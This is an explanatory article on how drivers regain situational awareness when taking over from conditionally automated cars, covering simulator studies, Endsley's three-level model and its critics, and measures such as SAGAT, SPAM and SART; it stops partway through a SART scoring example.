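# Situational awareness and its limited explanatory value in driver takeovers from automated driving

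## Taking back control from an automated car

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means and what it will do next. Some cars can drive themselves under set conditions, and when those conditions end, the person in the driving seat, who may have been reading for twenty minutes, has to take over. Most research on these takeovers assumes that they go well if the driver quickly works out what is happening on the road. However, when researchers try to predict how a takeover will go, a measure of the driver's awareness adds little to some of their predictions once they account for how much spare capability the driver had.

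### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the terms usually used for driving automation. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed and a Level 2 system does both, but at either level the person must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is on. Level 4 and 5 systems can also bring the car to safety without human help, Level 4 under set conditions and Level 5 wherever a person could drive.

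At Level 3, which SAE calls conditional driving automation, the person need not watch the road but must take over on request. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, adds that the person must respond to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect its driving, which would presumably include a burst tyre.

SAE defines the levels by the roles the person and the car are supposed to play. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under this definition, but is neglecting that role. The label "Level 3" therefore specifies what the person must do when the car signals them to take over, but not whether they can do it.

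Few people have taken back control from an automated car in their own vehicle. BMW began selling a Level 3 system for its 7 Series in March 2024, for 6,000 euros extra. It worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that BMW had dropped the option from the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand and limited benefit to customers. Mercedes removed its own version, which ran at up to 95 km/h, from the updated S-Class. General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for a 2028 Cadillac (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests on public roads in Hefei, China, but its permit does not let it sell such cars (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). Nearly everything researchers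 know about takeovers therefore comes from driving simulators.

### Seven seconds on a motorway

A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a car that is driving itself through congested motorway traffic when it meets emergency crews directing all traffic to the exit after a crash. The system can't follow directions from people in the road, so it issues a takeover request.

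The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its automation. A non-driving task is whatever the driver does while the car drives itself. On the road that might be email or a film, but laboratory researchers often prefer a memory task because they can set its difficulty and check that people are doing it.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) staged a typical takeover with 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated road was a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. While the car drove, each driver watched a blue box jump around a screen and pressed a button whenever it returned to the position it had held a set number of steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, three beeps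 sounded and a text alert appeared on the windscreen. A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, and the driver had to take control, change lanes to pass it, and hand the driving back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with the road empty, moderately busy or busy and the memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. In total, 466 takeovers gave usable data.

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 m each second, so the stopped vehicles ahead are about 194 m away when the first beep sounds. A driver who needs three seconds to respond might spend the first hearing the beeps, dropping the memory task and looking up, while the car travels 28 m. In the next second they find the stopped vehicles, put their hands on the wheel and press the button that turns on manual control, which leaves 139 m. They spend the third checking the mirror and choosing between braking and swerving, then turn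 the wheel with about 111 m left.

Each further second of delay sharply increases the braking needed to stop in time. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car must brake at *v*²/2*d*. With 111 m left, that is about 3.5 m/s², which is firm but manageable. A driver who waits five seconds has 56 m left and needs 6.9 m/s², close to a full emergency stop. After six seconds, the car would need almost 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so only steering can avoid a collision.

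The driver's three seconds are the takeover time, the time from the request to the first deliberate steering or pedal input. It is easily confused with the time budget, which is the time that the situation (or the experimenter's script) allows for taking over. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, notes that some experiments have recorded takeover times as short as one second, which Lu considers too short for anyone to have grasped the traffic situation.

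### How researchers score a takeover

Liang and colleagues recorded ten outcomes for each takeover, and between them these cover most of what other laboratories measure.

| Outcome | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | Seconds from the request until the eyes first settle on the road |
| Time to press the takeover button | Seconds from the request until the driver switches to manual control |
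| Takeover time | Seconds from the request until the first deliberate steering or pedal input |
| Rating of the time available | Seconds the driver would have liked to add or remove, from −10 to +10 |
| Rating of risk | Agreement, from 1 to 5, with having worried about an accident |
| Rating of satisfaction | Agreement, from 1 to 5, with having been satisfied with one's own performance |
| Minimum time to collision | The closest the car came to the crash, in seconds |
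| Maximum steering angle | The sharpest turn of the wheel |
| Maximum acceleration | The strongest increase in speed, in m/s² |
| Maximum deceleration | The hardest braking, in m/s² |

The first three rows cover response speed. The other seven cover takeover quality, meaning how safely and smoothly the driver acted, as rated by the driver or judged from the car's motion between the request and the lane change.

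Time to collision is the time two objects would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, it is the distance divided by the car's speed. If the driver above never brakes and clears the lane two seconds after first turning the wheel, the time to collision falls from seven seconds to a minimum of two before the danger passes. A higher minimum means a wider margin of safety.

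The three maxima stand for abruptness. They are rough guides, since hard braking is sometimes exactly what a situation calls for.

Laboratories also differ in when they start and stop timing a takeover. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, counted a takeover as begun when the steering wheel had turned more than 2° or the brake pedal had moved more than 10% of its travel. In their simulator, the automation switched off at the takeover request. In the Delft simulator, it stayed on until the driver pressed a button, which some drivers forgot to do. Takeover times from different laboratories are therefore not strictly comparable.

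### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Two drivers might respond differently to the same takeover request. One might brake hard after 0.8 seconds without checking the mirror, while a van follows 20 m behind. The other might take 2.5 seconds, see the van, find the next lane empty and move over gently. By takeover time alone, the first driver does much better. But as Liang and colleagues note, responding quickly by braking hard makes the ride less comfortable and forces the vehicles behind to react.

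Du and colleagues' measurements show that a quick takeover can still be a poor one. They tested 40 university students, some of whom had to change lanes around an obstacle 100 m ahead, both on an urban road at 35 mph and on a highway at 60 mph. Because the distance was fixed, the higher speed cut the time budget from 6.39 seconds to 3.73. The drivers began to act about equally soon, after an average of 2.05 seconds in town and 1.78 on the highway, a difference small enough to be chance. But peak acceleration in any direction averaged 3.44 m/s² in town and 6.56 on the highway, and the average minimum time to collision fell from 1.63 seconds to 0.41. Four of the five crashes in the experiment happened on the highway. The analysis excluded crashes from the time-to-collision figures, so the highway average is, if anything, too high.

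The highway drivers had less time and were going faster, which probably accounts for most of the difference, so the experiment does not show that reacting quickly makes people drive badly. But anyone who looked only at reaction times would have rated the two sets of takeovers as about equally good. A measure of the driver's state might therefore predict how soon people act but not how well, or the other way round.

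### What it means to "explain" an outcome

In this literature, "explain" has a statistical meaning that is weaker than its everyday one. A measure explains an outcome to the extent that knowing the measure improves predictions of the outcome.

The simplest measure of how two quantities are related is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1. At 1, the two rise together in a perfect straight line; at −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises; at 0, they have no straight-line relation. For example, if awareness helps drivers act sooner, awareness scores and takeover times should correlate negatively.

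A prediction model can use many measures at once, and then researchers ask how far its predictions miss. Take four takeovers that lasted 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 seconds. Someone who knows nothing about the drivers can do no better than guess the average, 2.5 seconds, every time. The squares of those misses add up to 2.5. Now suppose a model predicts 2.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.0 seconds. Its squared misses add up to only 0.5, so it has removed 80% of the original squared error. That share is R squared, or the share of variance explained:

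R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

In a linear regression on a single measure, R squared is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 therefore explains 9% of the variance, though it can look fairly strong in a results table.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) describes the same misses in the units of the outcome. It is the square root of the average squared error, which is 0.35 seconds for the four takeovers above. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so many researchers also report the mean absolute error, the average size of a miss, which here is 0.25 seconds. Real predictions are much less accurate than this toy example. When Liang and colleagues predicted takeover time from driver characteristics alone (stable traits such as age, experience and driving style), the RMSE was 1.31 seconds and the mean absolute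 error was 1.01 seconds. At motorway speed, a car travels about 28 m in one second. They report no R squared, so readers can see whether adding a measure reduces the error, but not what share of the variation the model accounts for. A 10% cut in RMSE is a 19% cut in squared error, so percentage reductions in the two should not be compared directly.

Their models were boosted decision trees, built with a program called XGBoost. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is over 50 or drives every day, and predicts one value for each resulting group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions.

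A model this flexible can nearly memorise its data and then fail on new cases. Testing it on held-out data, meaning cases not used to build it, shows whether this has happened. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. Liang and colleagues describe this procedure for their ranking of individual predictors but not for their comparison of whole models. Each of their drivers contributed up to nine takeovers, so a random split would put the same person in both the training and test data. A model could then in effect recognise a driver by age and mileage and reuse what that person did in the training data, which would make driver characteristics in particular look more predictive than they are. Keeping all of a driver's takeovers in the same part avoids this problem.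 Liang and colleagues do not specify which kind of split they used.

Researchers find out what a single measure contributes by building the model with and without it and comparing the errors. Liang and colleagues built four versions for each outcome: driver characteristics alone, characteristics plus awareness, characteristics plus spare capacity (roughly, how far a driver's capability exceeds what the task demands), and all three together. A measure's added explanatory value is how much it improves a model that already includes the others.

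This is a stricter test than asking whether the measure predicts anything by itself. Suppose older drivers take over more slowly and the model already includes age. Years since passing the driving test will also correlate with takeover time, simply because older people have mostly held a licence for longer, but adding those years to the model will barely reduce the error.

How well a variable predicts takeovers does not show whether it affects them. Having held a licence for decades, for example, may predict slower takeovers without causing them. A real cause can also fail to improve a prediction if another measure in the model already carries the same information, or if the cause is measured too crudely. Situational awareness could therefore be essential to a safe takeover without reducing a model's prediction error.

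## How a driver regains awareness, on Endsley's model

Fighter pilots talked about situational awareness decades before researchers formally defined it. Most takeover research relies on a model by the engineer Mica Endsley. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) describes how people make decisions while a situation keeps changing, and treats awareness as the knowledge they base those decisions on.

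The model divides this knowledge into three levels. Perception means noticing the relevant things nearby and their current state, such as a car in the mirror. Comprehension means working out what they imply for the driver's goals. The car in the mirror matters much more to a driver who wants to pull out than to one who is staying in lane. Projection means foreseeing what those things will do in the next few seconds. Researchers often number the levels from 1 to 3, but these numbers are unrelated to SAE's levels of automation.

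In Endsley's model, attention and working memory are the main limits on awareness. A driver can look at only one place at a time. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, but only a few things at once and only briefly, so someone who looks from the road to the mirror may forget part of what was on the road. Long-term knowledge eases both limits. An experienced driver recognises flashing lights and a row of cones as a closed lane without reasoning it out, and already knows how traffic behaves when a lane closes. Psychologists call this learned knowledge of how something works a mental model. The driver's goals determine where they look and which facts count as relevant, although a loud or sudden event can override those goals.

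The levels build on each other but need not come in order. Endsley stressed this in 2015, after critics had read the model as a one-way sequence. Projection can guide perception, as when a driver who expects a queue beyond the next bend searches for brake lights. Drivers can also make assumptions about what they haven't seen, for instance that nobody is overtaking on a quiet road, and usually be right.

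Deciding what to do and doing it are separate steps that come after awareness, and a driver can fail at either despite good awareness. Good awareness therefore makes a good takeover more likely but does not guarantee one.

### One takeover, level by level

The driver in the earlier example is heading for a crash at 100 km/h. If a car in the left lane is 40 m behind at the takeover request and doing 120 km/h, it gains 5.6 m every second. Three seconds after the request, when the driver has checked the mirror, the car is 23 m behind and the crash is 111 m away.

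To perceive the situation, the driver must see the stopped vehicles and the car in the mirror. To comprehend it, they must realise that the vehicles ahead are stationary rather than slow, that the automation will not deal with them, and that the car behind is about to fill the space the driver would escape into.

Projection is harder because it combines all these movements. If the driver pulls out at once, taking two seconds, the other car will be only 12 m behind and still closing. If they instead brake at 3.5 m/s², just enough to stop short of the crash, the other car will be past them in about three seconds, with the crash still 43 m ahead. They can then either pull out behind it at about 60 km/h or keep braking and stop.

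Each level can fail in its own way. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, which applies Endsley's ideas to hospitals, reproduces her list of errors. Perception fails when information is missing or hard to make out, or when the person does not look at it, misreads it or forgets it. For example, the driver might notice the overtaking car, look back at the crash, forget the car and pull out in front of it.

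Comprehension fails when a person has no suitable mental model, applies the wrong one or relies too heavily on what is usually true. A driver who mistakes the stopped vehicles for slow traffic will brake too gently, and one who expects the car to brake by itself may not brake at all.

Projection, too, can fail because the person lacks a mental model, or because they expect current trends to continue. For example, the driver might wait for the other car to pass even though its driver has also seen the crash and started braking.

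Several of these errors could lead to the same collision, so the outcome alone does not show which level failed. A driver could also get all three levels right and then lose control by turning the wheel too sharply. Another might notice only the beeps, brake hard and stop in time. A weak relation between awareness and takeover quality would therefore not refute Endsley's model, but this makes the model harder to test.

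### How awareness fades while the car drives

A driver who looks up from a film has lost track of the traffic because they have forgotten some of what they saw earlier and much of what they remember is out of date. In 20 seconds, a car travelling 20 km/h faster than theirs gains about 110 m, enough to go from well behind them to well ahead. Knowledge of things that change slowly, such as which road they are on and roughly how busy it is, lasts longer.

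Researchers describe such a driver as "out of the loop". In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues note that the driver is out of the loop physically as well as mentally, because they have stopped steering and using the pedals.

People can fall out of the loop even when their job is to watch the road. Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, tested 39 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove two nearly identical 18 km stretches of urban road, one by hand and one with the car steering itself and keeping two seconds behind the vehicle in front. In the automated drive, they took their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but had to oversee the driving at all times, so the set-up was closer to SAE Level 2 than to Level 3.

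Three times on each stretch, the vehicle in front braked at 6 m/s², more than twice as hard as the automation could. Each time, the drivers had about three seconds' notice from traffic lights changing to amber, a car emerging from a side road, or an oncoming car starting to turn across the traffic.

When driving by hand, people braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the brake lights ahead came on. With the automation on, they braked after 1.9 seconds, by which time a car at 40 mph would have travelled another 27 m. The average minimum gap to the vehicle in front fell from 2.5 to 1.6 seconds. When the car emerged from the side road, almost all the drivers braked only after the automation had sounded an alarm. At the traffic lights, which were easier to spot, 20 of the 39 braked only after the alarm.

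Merat and Jamson interpret the delay as a sign of reduced awareness, but they inferred awareness from the braking itself. They acknowledge that the drivers may have trusted the car to handle the situation and stepped in only when it plainly could not. Moving a foot back to the pedal presumably also accounted for part of the delay.

### Why the hands and eyes return first

After a takeover request, drivers look up and take the wheel long before they know what the traffic is doing. Lu cites a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked away from their non-driving task after an average of 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3 seconds.

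The takeover request alone can trigger the driver's first two movements, looking up and reaching for the wheel. Neither requires information about the traffic, and the wheel is always in the same place. Understanding the traffic takes a series of glances, and the driver has to remember what each one showed while making the next. Judging a car's speed takes longer still, because a single glance shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving. The driver has to keep watching it, or look away and find it again.

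Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers returned their eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel almost by reflex, but those who had been busy with another task were worse at processing the traffic situation and keeping to the middle of the lane. Drivers may still steer unsteadily with both hands on the wheel. Other simulator studies in Lu's review suggest that they may need 20 or even 40 seconds to regain fully stable control.

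### How long the picture takes to build

Lu studied how awareness builds up in two experiments that involved no driving. In the first, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane. The clips included the mirrors and lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers placed the four or six surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or equally fast. Half of the viewers saw a shorter version of each clip and half saw a longer one with the same ending, so Lu could compare viewing times without changing the final scene.

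Viewers took longer to judge some features of the traffic than others. Their sideways errors, such as putting a car in the wrong lane, stopped shrinking after about three seconds of viewing. Their errors in the number of cars levelled off after about 7 seconds, and their errors in position after 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Speed judgements were better with the longer version of a clip in 23 of the 24 comparisons.

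Early in a clip, viewers divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. After seven seconds, they looked mostly at the road. Lu suggests that people first establish where the cars are and only then begin to track them.

In Endsley's terms, knowing the number and positions of the cars is perception, while relative speed is part of what a driver needs for projection. The task barely tested comprehension, since viewers never had to judge which cars mattered. The order still fits the view of Pampel and colleagues that a driver first needs to know whether the automation is on and where their own car and the others are. They think changes over time and the route to the destination can come slightly later.

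Lu's times cannot be used directly as time budgets. The viewers had no film to stop watching and knew that each clip was about to start, which should have made them faster than a driver in the middle of something else. Most were also young men from an engineering university. However, they had to remember every car, including some that a driver could safely ignore. Each car's speed was also within 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) of the viewer's own, so the distance to it changed by at most 7.5 m in three seconds. Drivers would probably notice larger speed differences sooner.

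*Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, by Lu, Happee and de Winter, later expressed this gradual build-up as a numerical model that predicts awareness from the time since the takeover request. Estimates of the time needed still vary widely. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British study, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds.

### Awareness and decisions in an emergency

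Nothing dangerous happened in those clips. In Lu's second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, but in some the car ahead braked to a standstill. By the end of those clips, that car was about 20 m away and the viewer's car was still travelling at 100 km/h, so braking alone could not prevent a crash. Viewers had five seconds to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake, or leave the automation in control. They then rebuilt the scene as in the first experiment.

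A hazard made little difference to how accurately viewers rebuilt the scene, except after the one-second clips. When the car ahead was a hazard in these clips, viewers made larger errors in position, and only 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror when the clip ended, compared with 48% when it was not. Lu likens this to "weapon focus", in which a gun draws a witness's attention away from everything else.

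Choosing what to do was harder. After watching clips of three to nine seconds, viewers chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75–80% when there was one. Longer clips did not improve their choices when there was a hazard, presumably because viewers could tell which lanes were blocked only near the end.

Endsley's model treats knowing the situation as separate from deciding what to do, and some of the answers show this separation. In the clips where swerving right was the correct choice, viewers chose left four times, and each time they afterwards placed a car directly beside their own in the left lane. They chose right 90 times, but in about eight of those cases they placed no car close by on the left.

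The method may account for part of this mismatch. Viewers chose under time pressure and then had to reconstruct a top-down view of a scene they had watched from the driver's seat. Lu also suspects that a habit of overtaking on the left influenced some of the choices.

### What a longer warning changes

If awareness takes several seconds to return, drivers who get a longer warning should notice more. Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) tested this with 50 drivers in a simulator. The drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. One group then had four seconds between the takeover request and manual driving, and the other had six.

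The route contained eight latent hazards, places where an alert driver could see that a danger might develop, though none did. For example, a parked van might hide a pedestrian. An eye tracker recorded whether the drivers looked at these places after taking over. The four-second group looked at an average of 29% of the hazards and the six-second group at 47%.

Two more seconds helped considerably, but even the six-second group missed more than half of the hazards. Drivers can also look at something without grasping why it matters, so they may have understood fewer hazards than they looked at. In another simulator study that Lu cites, Samuel and colleagues compared warnings of 4 to 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds of warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

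Pampel and colleagues compared a five-second warning with a 50-second one, which is about what a car might give before a known motorway exit. The 16 drivers faced no emergency and could not take over until the warning period ended. In the first minute of manual driving, the drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate awareness after the longer warning.

Playing a tablet game beforehand made both worse. But drivers who had not been playing steered worse for the first ten seconds, which could be chance because there were only 16 participants.

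### What else influences awareness at takeover

The time available is one of many influences on how a driver regains awareness. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 34 empirical studies, lists 23 factors that affect a driver's awareness when taking back control. It sorts them into four groups: the task and the automated system, the traffic situation, the individual driver, and the non-driving task. With only 34 studies for 23 factors, there is probably little evidence on some of them.

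Lu's first experiment illustrates two of these groups, the situation and the individual. Viewers found it harder to place cars that were farther away and to reproduce denser traffic, and those who drove more often made smaller errors in position and speed. However, viewers who found the task difficult or felt they had too little time did not reliably do worse.

A model that predicts takeovers from driving experience may therefore already contain some information about the driver's awareness.

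### Is awareness a cause or only a label?

*State-of-Science*, a review of situational awareness in individuals, teams and systems, notes that the concept has no universally accepted definition and is unusually contentious.

One objection is that explanations in terms of awareness can be circular. An investigator might conclude that a driver crashed because they had lost awareness, when the only evidence for the loss is the crash. Flach (1995) warned of this in *Situation Awareness*. Merat and Jamson's experiment is open to the objection because late braking was their evidence for poor awareness, so poor awareness cannot also explain the late braking. Lu's second experiment avoids the problem by scoring participants' reconstruction of the scene separately from their decisions. Defenders of the concept argue more generally that the claim that awareness matters is testable, because a separate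 measure of awareness can fail to predict performance.

Flach argues more broadly that awareness is useful as a description but should not be treated as a cause. "Lost awareness" might summarise a missed mirror check, a misjudged speed and a false belief about the automation. Any of these could spoil a takeover, and it is not obvious what the summary adds. Pampel and colleagues cite Dekker's related complaint that attributing accidents to one person's loss of awareness is too limiting.

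Endsley replies that awareness is a state of knowledge, distinct from the processes that produce it, and that what people know affects what they do. In 2015 she also rejected the charge that the concept is used to blame operators. In her view, investigators who find that someone lacked awareness should ask why, and the answer may be a badly designed display.

Endsley seems right that a driver's knowledge can affect how they act. A driver who knows that the left lane is occupied will usually act differently from one who believes it is empty. But that difference comes from one piece of knowledge, which a driver could have while knowing little about the rest of the road. An overall awareness score may therefore not show whether the driver knows the one fact on which a takeover depends.

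Other researchers object to locating awareness in one person's head. Stanton and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, treat it as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. In one of their examples, a firefighter decides to evacuate when the reading on a gas analyser crosses a threshold, which neither the firefighter nor the device could have done alone. Salmon and colleagues, whom Pampel and colleagues cite, applied the same idea to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The official investigation found that the crew were at first unaware of the aircraft's state, whereas Salmon's team argued that the whole system had lost awareness, beginning with the aircraft's equipment.

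Endsley answered in 2015 that devices hold information but are not aware of anything, and that the person making the decision still has to know what matters. After a takeover, that person is the driver. A car with rear-facing sensors may have been tracking an overtaking vehicle's speed for 20 seconds, and speed is what Lu's viewers were slowest to acquire. If the car hands over control without displaying that speed, the driver has to judge it from scratch using the mirror.

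## How a driver's awareness is measured

Researchers have to infer a driver's awareness from something they can record. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. They sorted the tools into four kinds: questions about the situation, people's ratings of their own awareness, ratings by an observer, and recordings of the body, such as eye tracking. The reviews link only six of the tools to drivers. For most of the 38 tools, Moens and colleagues found little evidence that the tool measures what it is meant to measure or gives consistent results.

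Observers mostly rate doctors and nurses at work. Takeover researchers rely on the other three kinds.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. Researchers stop the simulation without warning, hide the scene and ask the driver questions about it. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) describes a variant in which people watch a driving video, and at each pause the screen shows an empty version of the same scene.

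*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists what makes a good SAGAT question: it is clear, it concerns something relevant, and its answer is plainly right or wrong. If the simulation froze three seconds after the takeover request in the earlier example, with the crash 111 m ahead, the questions might be these:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which lane is blocked? | Your own |
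| Perception | Is there a car behind you in the left lane? | Yes |
| Comprehension | Are the vehicles ahead moving? | No |
| Comprehension | Can you move left now without forcing anyone to brake? | No |
| Projection | If you brake gently, will the car on the left pass you before you reach the crash? | Yes |
| Projection | At your present speed, how soon will you reach the crash? | In about four seconds |

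The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Suppose one driver gets only the second and fourth questions wrong, and another gets only the two projection questions wrong. Both score 67%, but the first driver is much more likely to pull out in front of the overtaking car. Moens and colleagues advise researchers not to combine scores across the three levels, because combining them would hide some of these differences.

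The questions can also give the driver information, as the fifth does by revealing that there is a car on the left. Sarter and Woods, whom Moens and colleagues cite, objected that SAGAT questions can jog people's memories and change what they regard as relevant, so the researchers may disturb the awareness they are trying to measure. This matters most when the driver has to keep driving afterwards.

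### Which facts matter in a takeover

A driver with seven seconds to act cannot take in everything on the road, but a plain SAGAT score weights every fact equally. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, object that the colour of a billboard then counts as much as what the vehicle in front is doing.

To find out which facts matter, these researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt collected what drivers had to know in seven earlier studies. This gave them 56 items for a takeover at roadworks and 62 for one at a crash. They described both scenes online to 78 people, who used a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint to rate how important each item was for taking over safely. The researchers then rescaled the average ratings and squared them to get a weight for each item. Squaring widens the gaps between items.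 For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 become weights of 0.81 and 0.25.

Next, 32 people drove both scenes in a simulator. The car drove itself for about ten minutes while they read on a phone or tablet. It then issued a takeover request, with a countdown to when the automation would switch off. Just before the countdown ended, the researchers froze the simulation and asked 21 questions of high, medium and low weight. The simulation then resumed and the driver had to steer through the scene.

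At the roadworks, drivers averaged 45.8% without the weights and 55.8% with them. At the crash, the two scores did not differ reliably. A higher weighted score means that drivers knew more of the heavily weighted facts, not that the weighted version is a better measure. Schwindt and colleagues had hoped to determine which version was better by comparing how closely each score correlated with takeover quality, but neither did.

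The answers show what drivers pick up first. In both scenes, the typical driver got 71% of the high-weight questions right. For the low-weight questions, the figure was 43% at the crash and only 14% at the roadworks. At least half the drivers got every navigation question wrong, such as how far it was to the next exit. They had presumably used their few seconds to take in the blocked lane and the cars around them, which is sensible but lowers an unweighted score.

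### Why freezes suit takeovers badly

Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and use at least two or three in each scenario. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions.

A takeover is so short that it leaves room for only one freeze, which has to come just when the driver is busiest. The Darmstadt researchers allowed up to six minutes for their 21 questions. Citing earlier work by Endsley, they argued that a pause of this length should not affect the driving that follows. That seems optimistic for a takeover, because the drivers had several minutes to think about a scene they would otherwise have had to deal with in seconds.

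Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) report in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* that Köhn and colleagues considered using SAGAT in a takeover study but decided against it because the interruptions might bring drivers back into the loop.

### Asking questions during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the scene stays visible while the person answers questions about it. Most answers are therefore correct, so researchers mainly score how quickly the person responds. The method is based on the idea that people do not need to memorise what they can look up. A driver who can't recall the speed limit but knows where the dashboard displays it will answer almost at once.

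In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested SPAM, SAGAT and a self-rating on 12 air traffic control instructors. Some of these researchers had introduced SPAM a few years earlier in a study of chess players. Each instructor controlled simulated air traffic for 30 minutes with each method. For SPAM, an experimenter phoned the instructor six times. When the instructor picked up, the experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and started a timer. Half the questions were about the present and half about the near future.

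The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer the question. Air traffic controllers can spare 14 seconds, but that is twice the time budget in the Delft takeovers. In a takeover, researchers would have to skip the phone call and ask something very short. Even then, a driver asked "Is there a car on your left?" will probably check the mirror and learn something they might otherwise have missed. The scoring also favors a driver who guesses at once over one who takes a second to look.

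Durso and colleagues also found that instructors who did well on SAGAT questions about the present did not reliably do well on questions about the future. The correlation was 0.35, which could easily be due to chance with 12 people. A single score may therefore combine two fairly separate abilities.

### How often each method detects a difference

Researchers often use these tools to compare two conditions, such as an old and a new display. If there is good reason to think awareness differs between the conditions, a good tool should detect the difference. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) defines a tool's sensitivity as the share of studies in which it does so. Across 243 studies, she reported sensitivities of 94% for SAGAT, 73% for other questions asked during the task, and 64% for SPAM.

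Moens and colleagues explain that the 94% comes only from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. Some of the other studies asked questions only at the end, froze the simulation just once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score. Takeover researchers often do at least one of these, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to their results, and it is still well above SPAM's.

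Sensitivity is also a rough measure, because it depends on how many people took part and whether awareness actually differed between the conditions. Studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, which would make every method look more sensitive than it is.

Endsley also found that SPAM is more disruptive than SAGAT. In 6 of the 15 studies that checked, SPAM made people perform worse or raised their workload. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found either effect. She adds that people can postpone a SPAM question until they are less busy, so their answers may describe only the quieter moments.

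Endsley was comparing her own method with its rivals. Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity comes from two of her reviews, although these draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. They still recommend SAGAT as the best method available. Evidence on its consistency is weaker. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to different questions are related, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. But a low value may not be a fault here, since a driver can know the speed limit without having noticed the car behind.

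### Letting drivers rate themselves

The simplest method is to ask drivers how aware they were, most commonly with a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Drivers usually fill it out after the drive, so researchers don't have to interrupt them. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) used SART instead of SAGAT for this reason.

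Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique* is a version with nine questions, each answered from 1 to 7. Three of them concern the demand on the driver's attention: how unstable, complicated and variable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention: how alert the driver was, how hard they were concentrating, how widely they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last two cover understanding, by asking how much information the driver took in and how familiar the situation was. The score is:

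awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a driver who has just steered around the crash rates the three demand questions 5, 6 and 4, for a total of 15. Their supply ratings are 6, 5, 4 and 3, which total 18, and their understanding ratings are 5 and 4, which total 9. Their awareness score is 9 − (15 − 18) = 12.

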